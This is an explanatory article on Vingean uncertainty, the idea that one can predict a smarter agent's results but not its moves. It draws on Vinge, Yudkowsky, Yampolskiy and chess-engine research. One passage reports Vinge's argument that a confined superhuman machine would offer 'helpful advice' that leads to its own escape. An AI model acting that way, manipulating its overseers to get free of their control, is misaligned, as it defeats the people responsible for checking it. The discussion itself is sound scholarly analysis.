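# Vingean uncertainty: predicting the aims and results of smarter agents, but not their moves

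## Vinge's unwritable story and the claims drawn from it

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more competent agent will do while being more confident of the result. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. A club player facing Deep Blue could not have predicted its next move, but could have predicted with near certainty that it would win.

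The term comes from writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It honours Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction author who, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. Vinge encountered the problem when he wanted to write about a character more intelligent than himself and found that he could not.

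### Terms

An agent is anything that selects actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. That outcome is its goal. Deep Blue's goal was to win the game. Calling this a goal doesn't imply that the machine had wishes. Its programmers built it to search through possible continuations and play the move that its calculations rated highest. Programs that play board games such as chess or Go are called engines.

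A domain is the set of situations, options and rules within which an agent acts. Deep Blue's domain was the chessboard. Competence is how reliably an agent reaches its goals in a given domain, despite the obstacles. An agent can be competent in one domain and helpless in another. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this in *Cognitive uncontainability*, its entry on agents whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in mind. A novice playing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Vinge and most of his readers speak of "smarter" agents, and from here on the word means "more competent in the domain in question".

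A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. Deep Blue's program amounted to one, since it returned a move for any position. The programmers had written the program and could read every line, but in a difficult position they could not tell which move it would return until they ran it.

### Campbell's letter

"Bookworm, Run!", the first story Vinge sold in the United States, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. He told Strange Horizons that its subject was intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise the abilities of an existing mind, in this case a chimpanzee's. Vinge said the "important" story would have been a sequel about the first amplified human being. He never wrote it, but he did once try something similar. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

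Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces the passage. Part of the lesson Vinge took from the letter was that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added an option Campbell had not mentioned, which was to show them as senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had done. Each option spares the author from writing the superior mind at full strength.

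By extrapolating a technology in a straightforward way, Vinge had arrived at a character he could not extrapolate. He expected the same difficulty to arise in human history once such minds existed outside fiction. He wrote that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could.

The letter is weak evidence for any of these claims. In it, an editor rejected one manuscript by a writer in his twenties, and Vinge quoted only the letter's opening, many years later. The claim "Neither can anyone else" needs an argument, and the quoted lines don't give one.

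### Vinge's Law and the ways round it

Yudkowsky restated the lesson as Vinge's Law, the rule that authors cannot write characters significantly smarter than themselves. He argued that an author would have to be that smart already to know how such a character would really think.

The word "significantly" matters because authors can write characters somewhat smarter than themselves. The simplest way is to spend more time thinking than the character does. Larry Niven, another science-fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author who spends a week on one second of a character's thought creates someone who thinks faster than any living person, and probably better than the author usually does.

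Arbital lists three further devices from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. An author can go back and plant in an early chapter the tool the hero will need later, so that hindsight looks like improvisation. An author can set only puzzles the character can solve, while the character seems to cope with whatever happens. An author can also decide that a plan works, even though many plans that seem brilliant fail outside fiction. Yudkowsky wrote that "you cannot get something for nothing" and thought these devices allowed only a limited breach of the Law.

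Vinge's advice to keep the superman offstage leads to another device, showing a character's results without the reasoning. The detective names the murderer or the general wins the battle, and the reader never learns how they worked it out. The author can do this with almost no thought, but asserts the character's brilliance without showing it.

Vinge later distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight. On that view, an author who takes extra time can match only the weak kind. The distinction may be less sharp than that, since a chess player given a day for each move plays better chess than the same player given a minute.

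Most of these devices don't help someone predict a real agent. Deep Blue's opponent could not go back and plant a resource in the opening, choose which problems would arise in the game, or decree that a clever-looking move was sound. Extra time and outside help, however, are useful for both writing and prediction. A novelist who needs a grandmaster's moves can take them from a published game or an engine, and a person with a second copy of Deep Blue could have used it to forecast the first one's moves. So the Law and its real-life counterpart both concern what people can do without help and in the time they have.

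In one respect, though, the forecaster has an easier job than the novelist. A novelist who wants to show a superior mind at work has to write down its thoughts and actions, but a forecaster who only wants to predict the outcome doesn't have to work them out.

### The 1993 essay and the replies to it

Vinge first used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. What followed, he told the panel, would be "fundamentally unintelligible". In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he compared it with a black hole, from which one can get only a few types of information. (A few is more than none, and the comparison is milder than the claim it was meant to illustrate.)

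Vinge gave the full statement in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993 that also circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and described this event as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future.

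The 1993 claim goes far beyond Vinge's Law, which concerns one person's ability to reproduce the thinking of one superior mind. The claim covers everything that happens once such minds drive events. Vinge departed from it in the same essay, when he argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge predicted that the faster mind would escape without saying what its advice would be.

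In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wanted the idea examined more closely. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The claim that the future would be unknowable drew more criticism than any other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out how strong that claim is. It implies that nobody could know much about the world after superintelligence, however hard they studied the question. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not predict the effects of their actions. Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Above all, people would build these minds and could influence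 what they valued, and a sufficiently powerful mind would make the world fit its values. Someone who knew those values could therefore roughly predict the outcome. Bostrom granted that this person might still be unable to compute which physical arrangement served the values best, or to imagine what it would be like to live in it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen took prediction to mean giving some futures a higher probability than others, rarely with certainty. An informed observer could do this before Bill Clinton defeated Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election. Nielsen predicted limits that would apply to any agent, however intelligent. No agent is likely to send signals faster than light, build a device that copies unknown quantum states, or efficiently solve certain problems that computer scientists have proved intractable. Physicists discovered the ban on quantum copying only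 in 1982, although it follows from elementary facts they had known since the 1920s, so people can continue to learn what a superior agent will be unable to do.

Nielsen's limits hold whatever the agent wants, which makes them the safer predictions. But they have fairly little content, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. Bostrom's forecast has more content because it assumes that somebody knows the agent's values and that the agent can impose them. He allowed that the builders might make a serious mistake and produce a mind with values they had not intended. A forecast based on the intended values would then fail.

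In his answer, Vinge defended a weaker claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He still had an intuition in favour of the stronger version, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, who held that a creature with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds at least in a general way. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. He also called speculation about superhuman minds "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be gradual, which makes sense only if such speculation can get something right. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although he still liked to use the word.

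### What Yudkowsky kept

Yudkowsky was one of the thirteen commentators, and in 1998 his view was close to Vinge's strong claim. He answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen term for declining a question as badly posed.

By September 2007 he had divided the claim into two, in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Under the heading "Event Horizon", the core claim was that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from anything that gadgets alone could bring. The strong claim was that to know where Deep Blue would play, one must play chess at Deep Blue's level, and "thus" the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The chess example does not support such a broad conclusion, because it concerns only moves, and many people who cannot guess a champion's moves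 can still say who is likely to win.

Yudkowsky made that second point a year later in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), arguing that knowledge of an agent's goal and trust in its ability can justify a forecast of the outcome. In his later writing, the only limit he keeps is the one on predicting actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the view that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. LessWrong's wiki entry *event horizon thesis* says we can expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals if we can predict what those goals will be, a condition that Bostrom's forecast also needed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who treats unpredictability as one of the basic limits on AI safety, also confines it to actions. Yampolskiy (2019) says it is impossible to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve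 its objectives.

The dispute over whether a program can surprise its maker is older than Vinge's story. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, in many cases because he had not bothered to work out what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", a line Yampolskiy uses as an epigraph. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did, replied that year that a machine has no will of its own and that its conclusions follow from the program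 and data people give it. Samuel's reply does not refute Wiener's warning, since Deep Blue's programmers could not work out its moves in their heads during the game, even though every move followed from its program and the position on the board.

### Three claims to keep apart

Vinge's Law is the rule that fiction writers cannot create convincing characters smarter than themselves. A convincing character who clearly outthinks the author would be evidence against it, although readers no smarter than the author may judge this poorly.

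Vinge's Principle is a claim about real agents. In domains too complicated for perfect play, a less competent agent cannot predict every move of a more competent one. A player who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the restriction to such domains, which matters because an attentive adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no opponent can be more competent. The Principle still allows a less competent agent to predict some moves, and a beginner can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen.

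An observer in a state of Vingean uncertainty doubts what an agent will do but is confident of the result. The Principle explains only the doubt. The confidence has to come from elsewhere, usually from knowing the agent's goal and how competent it is against the obstacles it faces. A beginner watching two equally strong grandmasters is not in this state. The beginner cannot predict either player's moves, as the Principle implies, but also has no idea who will win.

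## Why predicting every move would take equal skill

The argument for Vinge's Principle, that a perfect predictor of Deep Blue could simply copy its moves, has three premises:

1. The predictor can name the agent's move in every position, before the time for moving runs out.
2. Anyone who can name a move in time can also make it.
3. Competence in the domain depends only on which moves a player chooses.

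If all three hold, the predictor can play as well as the agent. Someone copying Deep Blue needs a reply to whatever the opponent does, so predicting the moves of one game isn't enough. The predictor has to know Deep Blue's policy, which is the move it would make in every position.

Vinge's Principle is the contrapositive of this argument. If a player is less competent than Deep Blue but can make any move she can name, and if only the choice of moves matters, then in at least one position she cannot name Deep Blue's move in time. The argument doesn't show how many such positions there are or how often they come up. According to Arbital, the argument also means that anyone who writes a chess program of superhuman strength gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

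### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy turned the same reasoning into a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He supposes that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict the system's decisions.

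Yampolskiy assumes, without saying so, that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it, and that making the same decisions as a smarter agent is enough to be as smart. He doesn't mention time or outside help, although a person with a copy of the system might predict it well. The proof also requires "accurately" to mean "without exception". Someone who predicted 99 of every 100 decisions could still fall short of superintelligence, so the proof doesn't rule out that degree of success. Yampolskiy acknowledges that imperfect prediction is possible when he says statistical prediction can do better than chance.

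He then concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This conclusion requires the further premise that nobody can know an agent's actions will all be safe without knowing what each one will be. Chess gives a reason to doubt that premise, since a spectator can be sure that Deep Blue will make only legal moves without being able to predict any of them.

An older theorem, from *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008), reaches a similar conclusion by counting. An observer with limited powers can distinguish only a fixed number of states of an entity and its surroundings. If each combination the observer could see always led to the same next one, the first repeated combination would start an endless cycle. Living things and machines die or break down instead, so a long enough life must include times when the entity acts differently in what look to the observer like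 the same circumstances. The paper concludes that any sufficiently intelligent entity is unpredictable. But this unpredictability comes from the observer's coarse view rather than the lack of skill that Vinge's Principle is about, so a grandmaster who could see only half the board would have the same trouble predicting a beginner.

### Paper, copies and written plans

In principle, a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. But Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second, and a person who managed one position a minute would need about 190 years to reproduce one second of its search.

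This person could also play Deep Blue's moves, if the opponent were willing to wait. With unlimited time, someone working on paper can therefore predict Deep Blue perfectly and play as well as it does, but can do neither with three minutes per move. The reader took the example to suggest that Deep Blue is only faster than people, not more intelligent. Vinge's Principle holds either way, as long as the predictor and the player have the same amount of time.

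A person with a second copy of Deep Blue could use it to choose moves as well as to predict them, and so would no longer be a weaker player than Deep Blue. The Principle compares an agent with a predictor plus any help the predictor has, and here the two are equally skilled.

Even a copy of a program can't predict its moves well unless the program does the same thing each time, so equal skill is not enough for prediction. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, adds some randomness when set to play below full strength. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, ran 100,000 games between weakened copies of Stockfish and found that almost every game had reached a different position by White's tenth move.

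An agent can also write its plan down. Suppose a grandmaster shows a beginner the next five moves of an attack. If the grandmaster keeps to the plan, the beginner can now predict those moves, and could also play them. But the plan covers only the replies the grandmaster considered, so after an unexpected reply the beginner can predict the next move no better than before. A plan that covered every reply would be a complete policy, and a beginner who could consult it quickly enough would play like a grandmaster.

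In all these cases, the predictor gains skill along with the ability to predict. The Principle therefore needs the words "unaided and in time", because without them anyone with a copy of the program would be a counterexample.

### Forced moves, equal moves and other kinds of skill

Some moves are easy to predict, and the Principle allows for that. A player whose king is in check may have only one legal reply, which a beginner can predict as reliably as a champion.

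Even players of the same strength cannot always predict each other's moves, because when several moves are equally good, neither player can tell which one the other will choose. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict the moves of Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine. They note in *Chessformer* that the best possible accuracy is well under 100%, partly because Leela's training games involve chance and partly because many positions have more than one best move.

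Failing to predict an agent's moves is poor evidence that the agent is superior. The best network that Monroe and colleagues built to predict human players' moves predicted only 57.1% of them correctly, and most of those players are far weaker than an engine.

Ties also suggest a slightly stronger version of the Principle. If a player could always list a few moves that she knew were each as good as the agent's choice, she could play any of them and do as well as the agent without predicting its exact move. A less competent player therefore cannot always make such a list either.

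The argument fails when skill depends on something other than choosing what to do. Anyone can predict that a champion sprinter will run straight down the lane as fast as possible, but few can run as fast. A tennis player may know where every serve will land and still be too slow to return it. The predictor may also lack the means to act, as when a clerk foresees every order a general will give but has no authority to give them. Chess suits the argument because both players have the same pieces, see the same board and are equally able to carry out the moves they choose.

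Within these limits, a less competent agent without help cannot predict every move of a more competent one in time, though it might still predict nearly all of them.

### What nearly perfect prediction is worth

Suppose someone predicts a stronger player's moves and plays them, and each prediction is wrong with probability *e*. Suppose also that a wrong move would lower the expected result by at most *c* if the stronger player took over immediately afterwards. Over a game of *n* moves, the predictor's expected result is at most *n* × *e* × *c* below the stronger player's.

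Suppose the copier takes over the stronger player's moves one at a time. Replacing the first move changes the result only if the prediction is wrong, so the average loss is at most *e* × *c*. Each further replacement adds at most the same amount, so when the copier plays all *n* moves, the average loss is at most *n* × *e* × *c*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound of this form for programs that learn by imitating an expert, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

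A predictor who is right about each of a stronger player's moves 95% of the time will make two errors on average in a game where that player makes 40 moves. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting the whole game is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. For an even chance, the predictor would need to be right about 98.3% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult games, so more games would have no errors and others would have several.

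How much those two errors matter depends on *c*. Count a win as one point and a draw as half. If no error loses more than 0.02 points, the copier loses at most 0.04 points a game, which few opponents would notice. But if a single error can turn a win into a loss, *c* is 1 and the bound is two points, which is useless because a game is worth only one.

Also, *e* has to be the error rate in the positions that the copier reaches. A spectator who predicts Deep Blue's moves during its games sees only positions that Deep Blue reached, but a copier who makes one mistake may land in a position that Deep Blue would have avoided, and make worse predictions there.

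If the error rate covers only the expert's positions, the guarantee is much weaker. Ross and colleagues give a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. With a penalty of at most 1 per step, 40 steps and a 5% error rate, the bound is 80, twice the maximum possible total. They also show that no better general guarantee exists, using an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence. If the program errs 5% of the time when it sees the correct previous item but has to rely on its own previous output, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of almost 16 errors in 40 items, not the two one might expect.

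A copier does better when the expert could recover from the copier's mistakes within a few steps. Each mistake then does limited harm, and the total harm grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

### Why a few positions can decide the result

Keren measured how much some moves in a chess game matter more than others. He had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, roughly the level of a player who is no longer a beginner. A helper, Stockfish at its full rating of 3190, could choose a few moves for White. Without help, White scored 0.515 points a game. When the helper chose one move at a random point in the game, White scored 0.512, which was no real difference. When it chose five moves at random points, the score rose only to 0.585.

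The timing made the help much more valuable. When the helper compared the likely gain from stepping in now with the gain from waiting, one move raised White's score to 0.705 and two moves raised it to 0.822. Each figure is an average over a million games.

Two predictors who both match an engine on 95% of its moves could therefore differ greatly in strength. One might err when several moves are nearly as good, and the other at the moment that decides the game. This inference is uncertain because Keren added strong moves to weak play, and removing a few from excellent play may have a different effect. The helper also needed an engine's judgement to recognise the right moment.

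A similar pattern appears outside games. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a small language model with one about twenty times its size. The small model was given what the large one had written so far and predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions differed from the large model's choices on only 11% of 7.6 million tokens. Yet when the small model wrote its own answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy was 4.8 times lower than the large model's.

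Fu and colleagues found that more than half of the differences were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". The others, about 5% of all tokens, changed the direction of the reasoning. The small model then had to continue from its own text, as a copier has to play on from a bad position. When a third program had the large model write the roughly 13% of tokens most likely to matter, accuracy rose to 4.6 times that of the small model alone.

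### Predicting Stockfish

In chess, researchers have measured both how often a program predicts an engine's moves and how well it plays by making the moves it predicts. Engines such as Stockfish and Deep Blue examine future moves before choosing one. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program could play well without doing this. The researchers took 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

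They then trained transformers, the type of neural network used in chatbots, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a network scored every legal move and took the one with the highest predicted value, without working through the opponent's replies.

The researchers tested agreement on positions from a thousand other games and measured playing strength in a tournament. They reported strength as Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them.

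| Player | Agreement with Stockfish's choice | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 2007 |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 2224 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, as used for training | 100% | 2706 |

The largest network disagreed with Stockfish on about 12 moves in 40. If the disagreements were independent, its chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be less than one in a million. It still reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, so most of its disagreements must have done little harm. Some were serious, though. Strong players who reviewed its games found that when it lost to other programs, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder.

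The experiment shows that rough prediction can produce strong play, but it is a less telling test of Vinge's Principle. The network was weaker than Stockfish and failed to predict all its moves, as the Principle implies, but an equally strong player would also have disagreed with Stockfish in some positions. The network also had some help during games, because it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all seemed certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish check them and choose one.

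The test positions came from games between other players, mostly people, so the 69.4% doesn't measure agreement in positions that the network itself reached. A network can play much worse in unfamiliar positions. The smallest network had a rating of 2054 against other programs on Lichess, but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network trained with a newer version of Stockfish and intended to choose moves in any position, the range that the argument for the Principle requires.

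Later programs are stronger at playing without search. In a tournament that Monroe and colleagues ran, their network was rated 2374 when it chose a move directly and 2466 when it scored every legal move, while the largest network from 2024 was rated 2299. They trained their network on games that Leela played against itself using search.

A chess network that matches reference moves more often does not always play better. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), one network matched Stockfish on 22.1% of moves and was rated 1075, while another matched it on 28.9% and was rated 1078. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the *Chessformer* network further on chess puzzles, which have known solutions. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points.

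Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. The move that a search spends the most effort on is only a rough guide to the best move for a player who cannot search. The training positions also come from games in which the searching player chose the moves, so they differ from the positions the imitator reaches when it plays on its own. Ross and colleagues had already analysed this mismatch in general terms.

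Search makes an engine much stronger. In a tournament held by Ruoss and colleagues, DeepMind's engine AlphaZero rated 1620 when it played its network's first choice and 2502 when it searched before moving. Someone who knew the network's first choice would still often be wrong about the move AlphaZero played after searching.

The ratings are uncertain. When researchers retested the 2024 networks against Stockfish for *CHSM8* (2026), the largest rated 2505 and the smallest 2403, a gap of about 100 points compared with almost 300 in the original tournament. Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster", because the networks' results against human players come from fast online games and nobody has tested them at the slower pace of serious tournaments. Despite these doubts, the results support the modest finding that a program can play well by following its predictions of a stronger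 engine's moves, even when nearly a third of those predictions are wrong.

### Predicting an invention

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used a related argument against the idea that history follows laws that make its course predictable. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will discover later, since anyone who could would already know it. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge.

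The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, a Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and by then has already invented the wheel. MacIntyre argues that nobody can predict a radically new concept in detail without first forming it.

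Predicting a chess move or an invention in enough detail gives the predictor the move or invention itself. One such prediction is enough to produce an invention, but a beginner who correctly predicts one of Deep Blue's moves may have been lucky and is still a beginner. Any player can write out the short list of legal moves, whereas before the wheel existed, nobody had a list of possible inventions that included it.

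The argument about inventions also doesn't depend on a difference in ability. Popper applied it to scientists predicting their own future results, and a forecaster as clever as the inventor would face the same obstacle. Its weakness is that it covers only what is really new. An engineer can often describe next year's car in some detail, because most of the parts already exist. Someone who reads a rival's secret blueprint can also predict the rival's next product without having invented it, though they then have the design too. Similarly, the beginner could predict moves from the grandmaster's written plan.

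Popper thought his argument still allowed some forecasts about society, such as an economic theory's prediction that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted, without describing a wheel, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

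## Being sure of the result while unsure of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", an invented grandmaster too weak to compete for the world title. Yudkowsky is a much worse player than either and can't tell them apart by their moves. In any position, his guess for either man's move would be the best move he could find himself. He then asks what he expects to see if he believes Kasparov is the better player.

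His answer is that the belief predicts the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, not a draw or a win for Mr. G. (He treats resigning as a move.) This prediction fits an enormous number of final positions but also rules out an enormous number. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is compared with Mr. G, the more probability he gives to a Kasparov win.

Elo ratings can quantify this belief. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) gives the formula: a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points a game on average. If Mr. G is rated 200 points below Kasparov, Kasparov should average 0.76 points a game, for example by winning 60% of games, drawing 32% and losing 8%. At those rates, a forecast that Kasparov will win a particular game is wrong 40% of the time, but he finishes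 ahead in about 98.5% of ten-game matches.

### The goal, the competence and the fit

Yudkowsky also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each crossing, he can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. Yet even before getting into the car, he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take a completely different route.

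The passenger's forecast gives the end of the journey but none of the turns, and it doesn't use the starting point. Most forecasts don't work this way. To predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, one normally has to work through the collisions. A coin that someone turns over once a minute is easier to predict, because if it shows heads now, it will show heads in 100 minutes. But the same rule also gives the face at every minute in between.

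The forecast depends on the friend wanting the passenger to catch the flight, being able to plan a route, and knowing the city well enough to do so. Yudkowsky describes the last of these as a relation between the friend and the city, and the passenger can know that it holds without knowing any of the streets. If the friend secretly wanted him to stay another day, the friend would use the same driving skill to take him somewhere else.

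In a game, an agent's surroundings include its opponent, so predicting the result requires knowing how the two compare. A club player could be sure of losing to Deep Blue, but Murray Campbell, one of its builders, could not be sure it would beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell recalls that he thought a drawn match the most likely result, and that he still expected a draw before the last game. He knew Deep Blue's goal perfectly and its competence better than any spectator did, but an earlier version had won only one of its six games against Kasparov the year before.

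We can assume that a chess player wants to win, but an observer often has to work out what an agent wants. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) suggests inferring an agent's goal from some of its past behaviour, judging its competence by that goal, and then testing both conclusions on behaviour not yet seen. Robin Hanson objected that, without some limit on the goals one considers, any behaviour could count as the successful pursuit of something. For example, a spectator could decide after each lost game that the player had wanted to lose. Yudkowsky replied that a supposed goal has to let an observer predict outcomes in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others.

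Sometimes knowing an intermediate goal is enough to predict a result. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could recognise the cables as an excellent way to carry electricity, and expect the machine to carry it efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecast of the result is more than a forecast of the moves added up over the whole game. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a forecaster gives a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue draws its move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in every position, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

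Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the forecaster gives each a probability of 5%. Two of the 20 would lose the game against good play, but she can't tell which two. RandomBlue has a 10% chance of playing one of them. If it faces the same odds on every turn, its chance of avoiding losing moves for 40 turns is 0.9^40, or 1.5%, and it has probably played at least one by its seventh turn. If Deep Blue plays a losing move only once in a thousand turns, its chance of avoiding them for 40 turns is 0.999^40, or 96%.

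The forecaster can consistently assign a total of 10% to the two losing moves and believe that Deep Blue will play a losing move only 0.1% of the time, because she doesn't know which moves lose. For her, any given move has a 90% chance of being one of the 18 sound moves, each of which Deep Blue plays with probability 0.999/18, or 5.55%. It has a 10% chance of being one of the two losing moves, each of which Deep Blue plays with probability 0.001/2, or 0.05%. The weighted average is exactly 5%, the probability she gave each move.

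The forecast is well calibrated, meaning that moves the forecaster calls 5% likely happen 5% of the time. But the list of probabilities doesn't include her belief that Deep Blue's choice depends on which moves are sound. RandomBlue chooses using only the list, so its choice has no such connection.

The 1.5% is not RandomBlue's chance of winning, because a weak opponent may fail to notice a losing move and punish it. But RandomBlue makes four losing moves on average in 40 turns, so its opponent gets several chances to punish one.

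Measurements of real players suggest that the assumed error rates are reasonable. Anderson and colleagues studied endgames with at most six pieces on the board, for which computers have worked out the result of every move under perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. In their model, amateurs in three-minute online games choose any given sound move about 15 times as often as any given blunder, and grandmasters about 100 times as often. The table applies those figures to positions with 18 sound moves and two blunders.

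| Player | Chance of a blunder on one move | Chance of none in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| RandomBlue, with equal odds for every move | 10% | 1.5% |
| Online amateur | 0.74% | 74% |
| Grandmaster | 0.11% | 96% |

Real positions vary much more than this, and endgames may not be typical. Still, the amateur does far better than RandomBlue. This supports Yudkowsky's point, made about an earlier version of the example with Kasparov in Deep Blue's place, that the randomised player is weaker than the forecaster whose guesses it uses. It is weaker because it only sometimes plays the move she thinks is best, while she always does.

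Some chess networks are close to a RandomBlue. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, a network trained to predict Stockfish's move was right 36.6% of the time and had a rating of 1467, against 2689 for Stockfish. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 1,100 games against Stockfish. A better network predicted the move 48.7% of the time and had a rating of 1995, so it would score nearly two points in 100 games. The first network always played its most likely move, so a version that drew moves at random from the same probabilities would probably have done even worse.

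Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, note that small chances of a mistake accumulate over a game. To add variety, they had their network choose the first five moves of its online games at random, but weighted the choice heavily towards the moves it rated highest. Miłosz and colleagues trained a network with a large bonus for spreading its probability over many moves. It still solved 83.1% of 10,000 chess puzzles, but it lost 933 of 1,000 games to the network it started from.

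Two players can also get the same results with different moves. Chess websites offer weakened engines that win and lose about as often as a person of a given level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that weakened versions of Stockfish don't play the moves such a person would play. So knowing how often one of these engines wins is little help in predicting its next move.

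### Why a surprising move counts in Deep Blue's favour

A move that the forecaster thought unlikely makes her expect the rest of the game to go worse for her if Deep Blue plays it, but makes her expect to win sooner if RandomBlue does. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, explains the difference.

Take a move that looks bad to her, so that she thinks it only 10% likely to be good. She believes Deep Blue would play it with probability 0.5 if it is good and 0.001 if it is bad. Before Deep Blue moves, she gives this move a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, which is about 5.1%. Then Deep Blue plays it. The chance that the move is good is now

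(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.05 / 0.0509 ≈ 98%.

RandomBlue uses only her forecast, so it plays the same move with probability 5.1% whether the move is good or bad. Its choice is no evidence about the move's quality, so the chance that the move is good stays at 10%.

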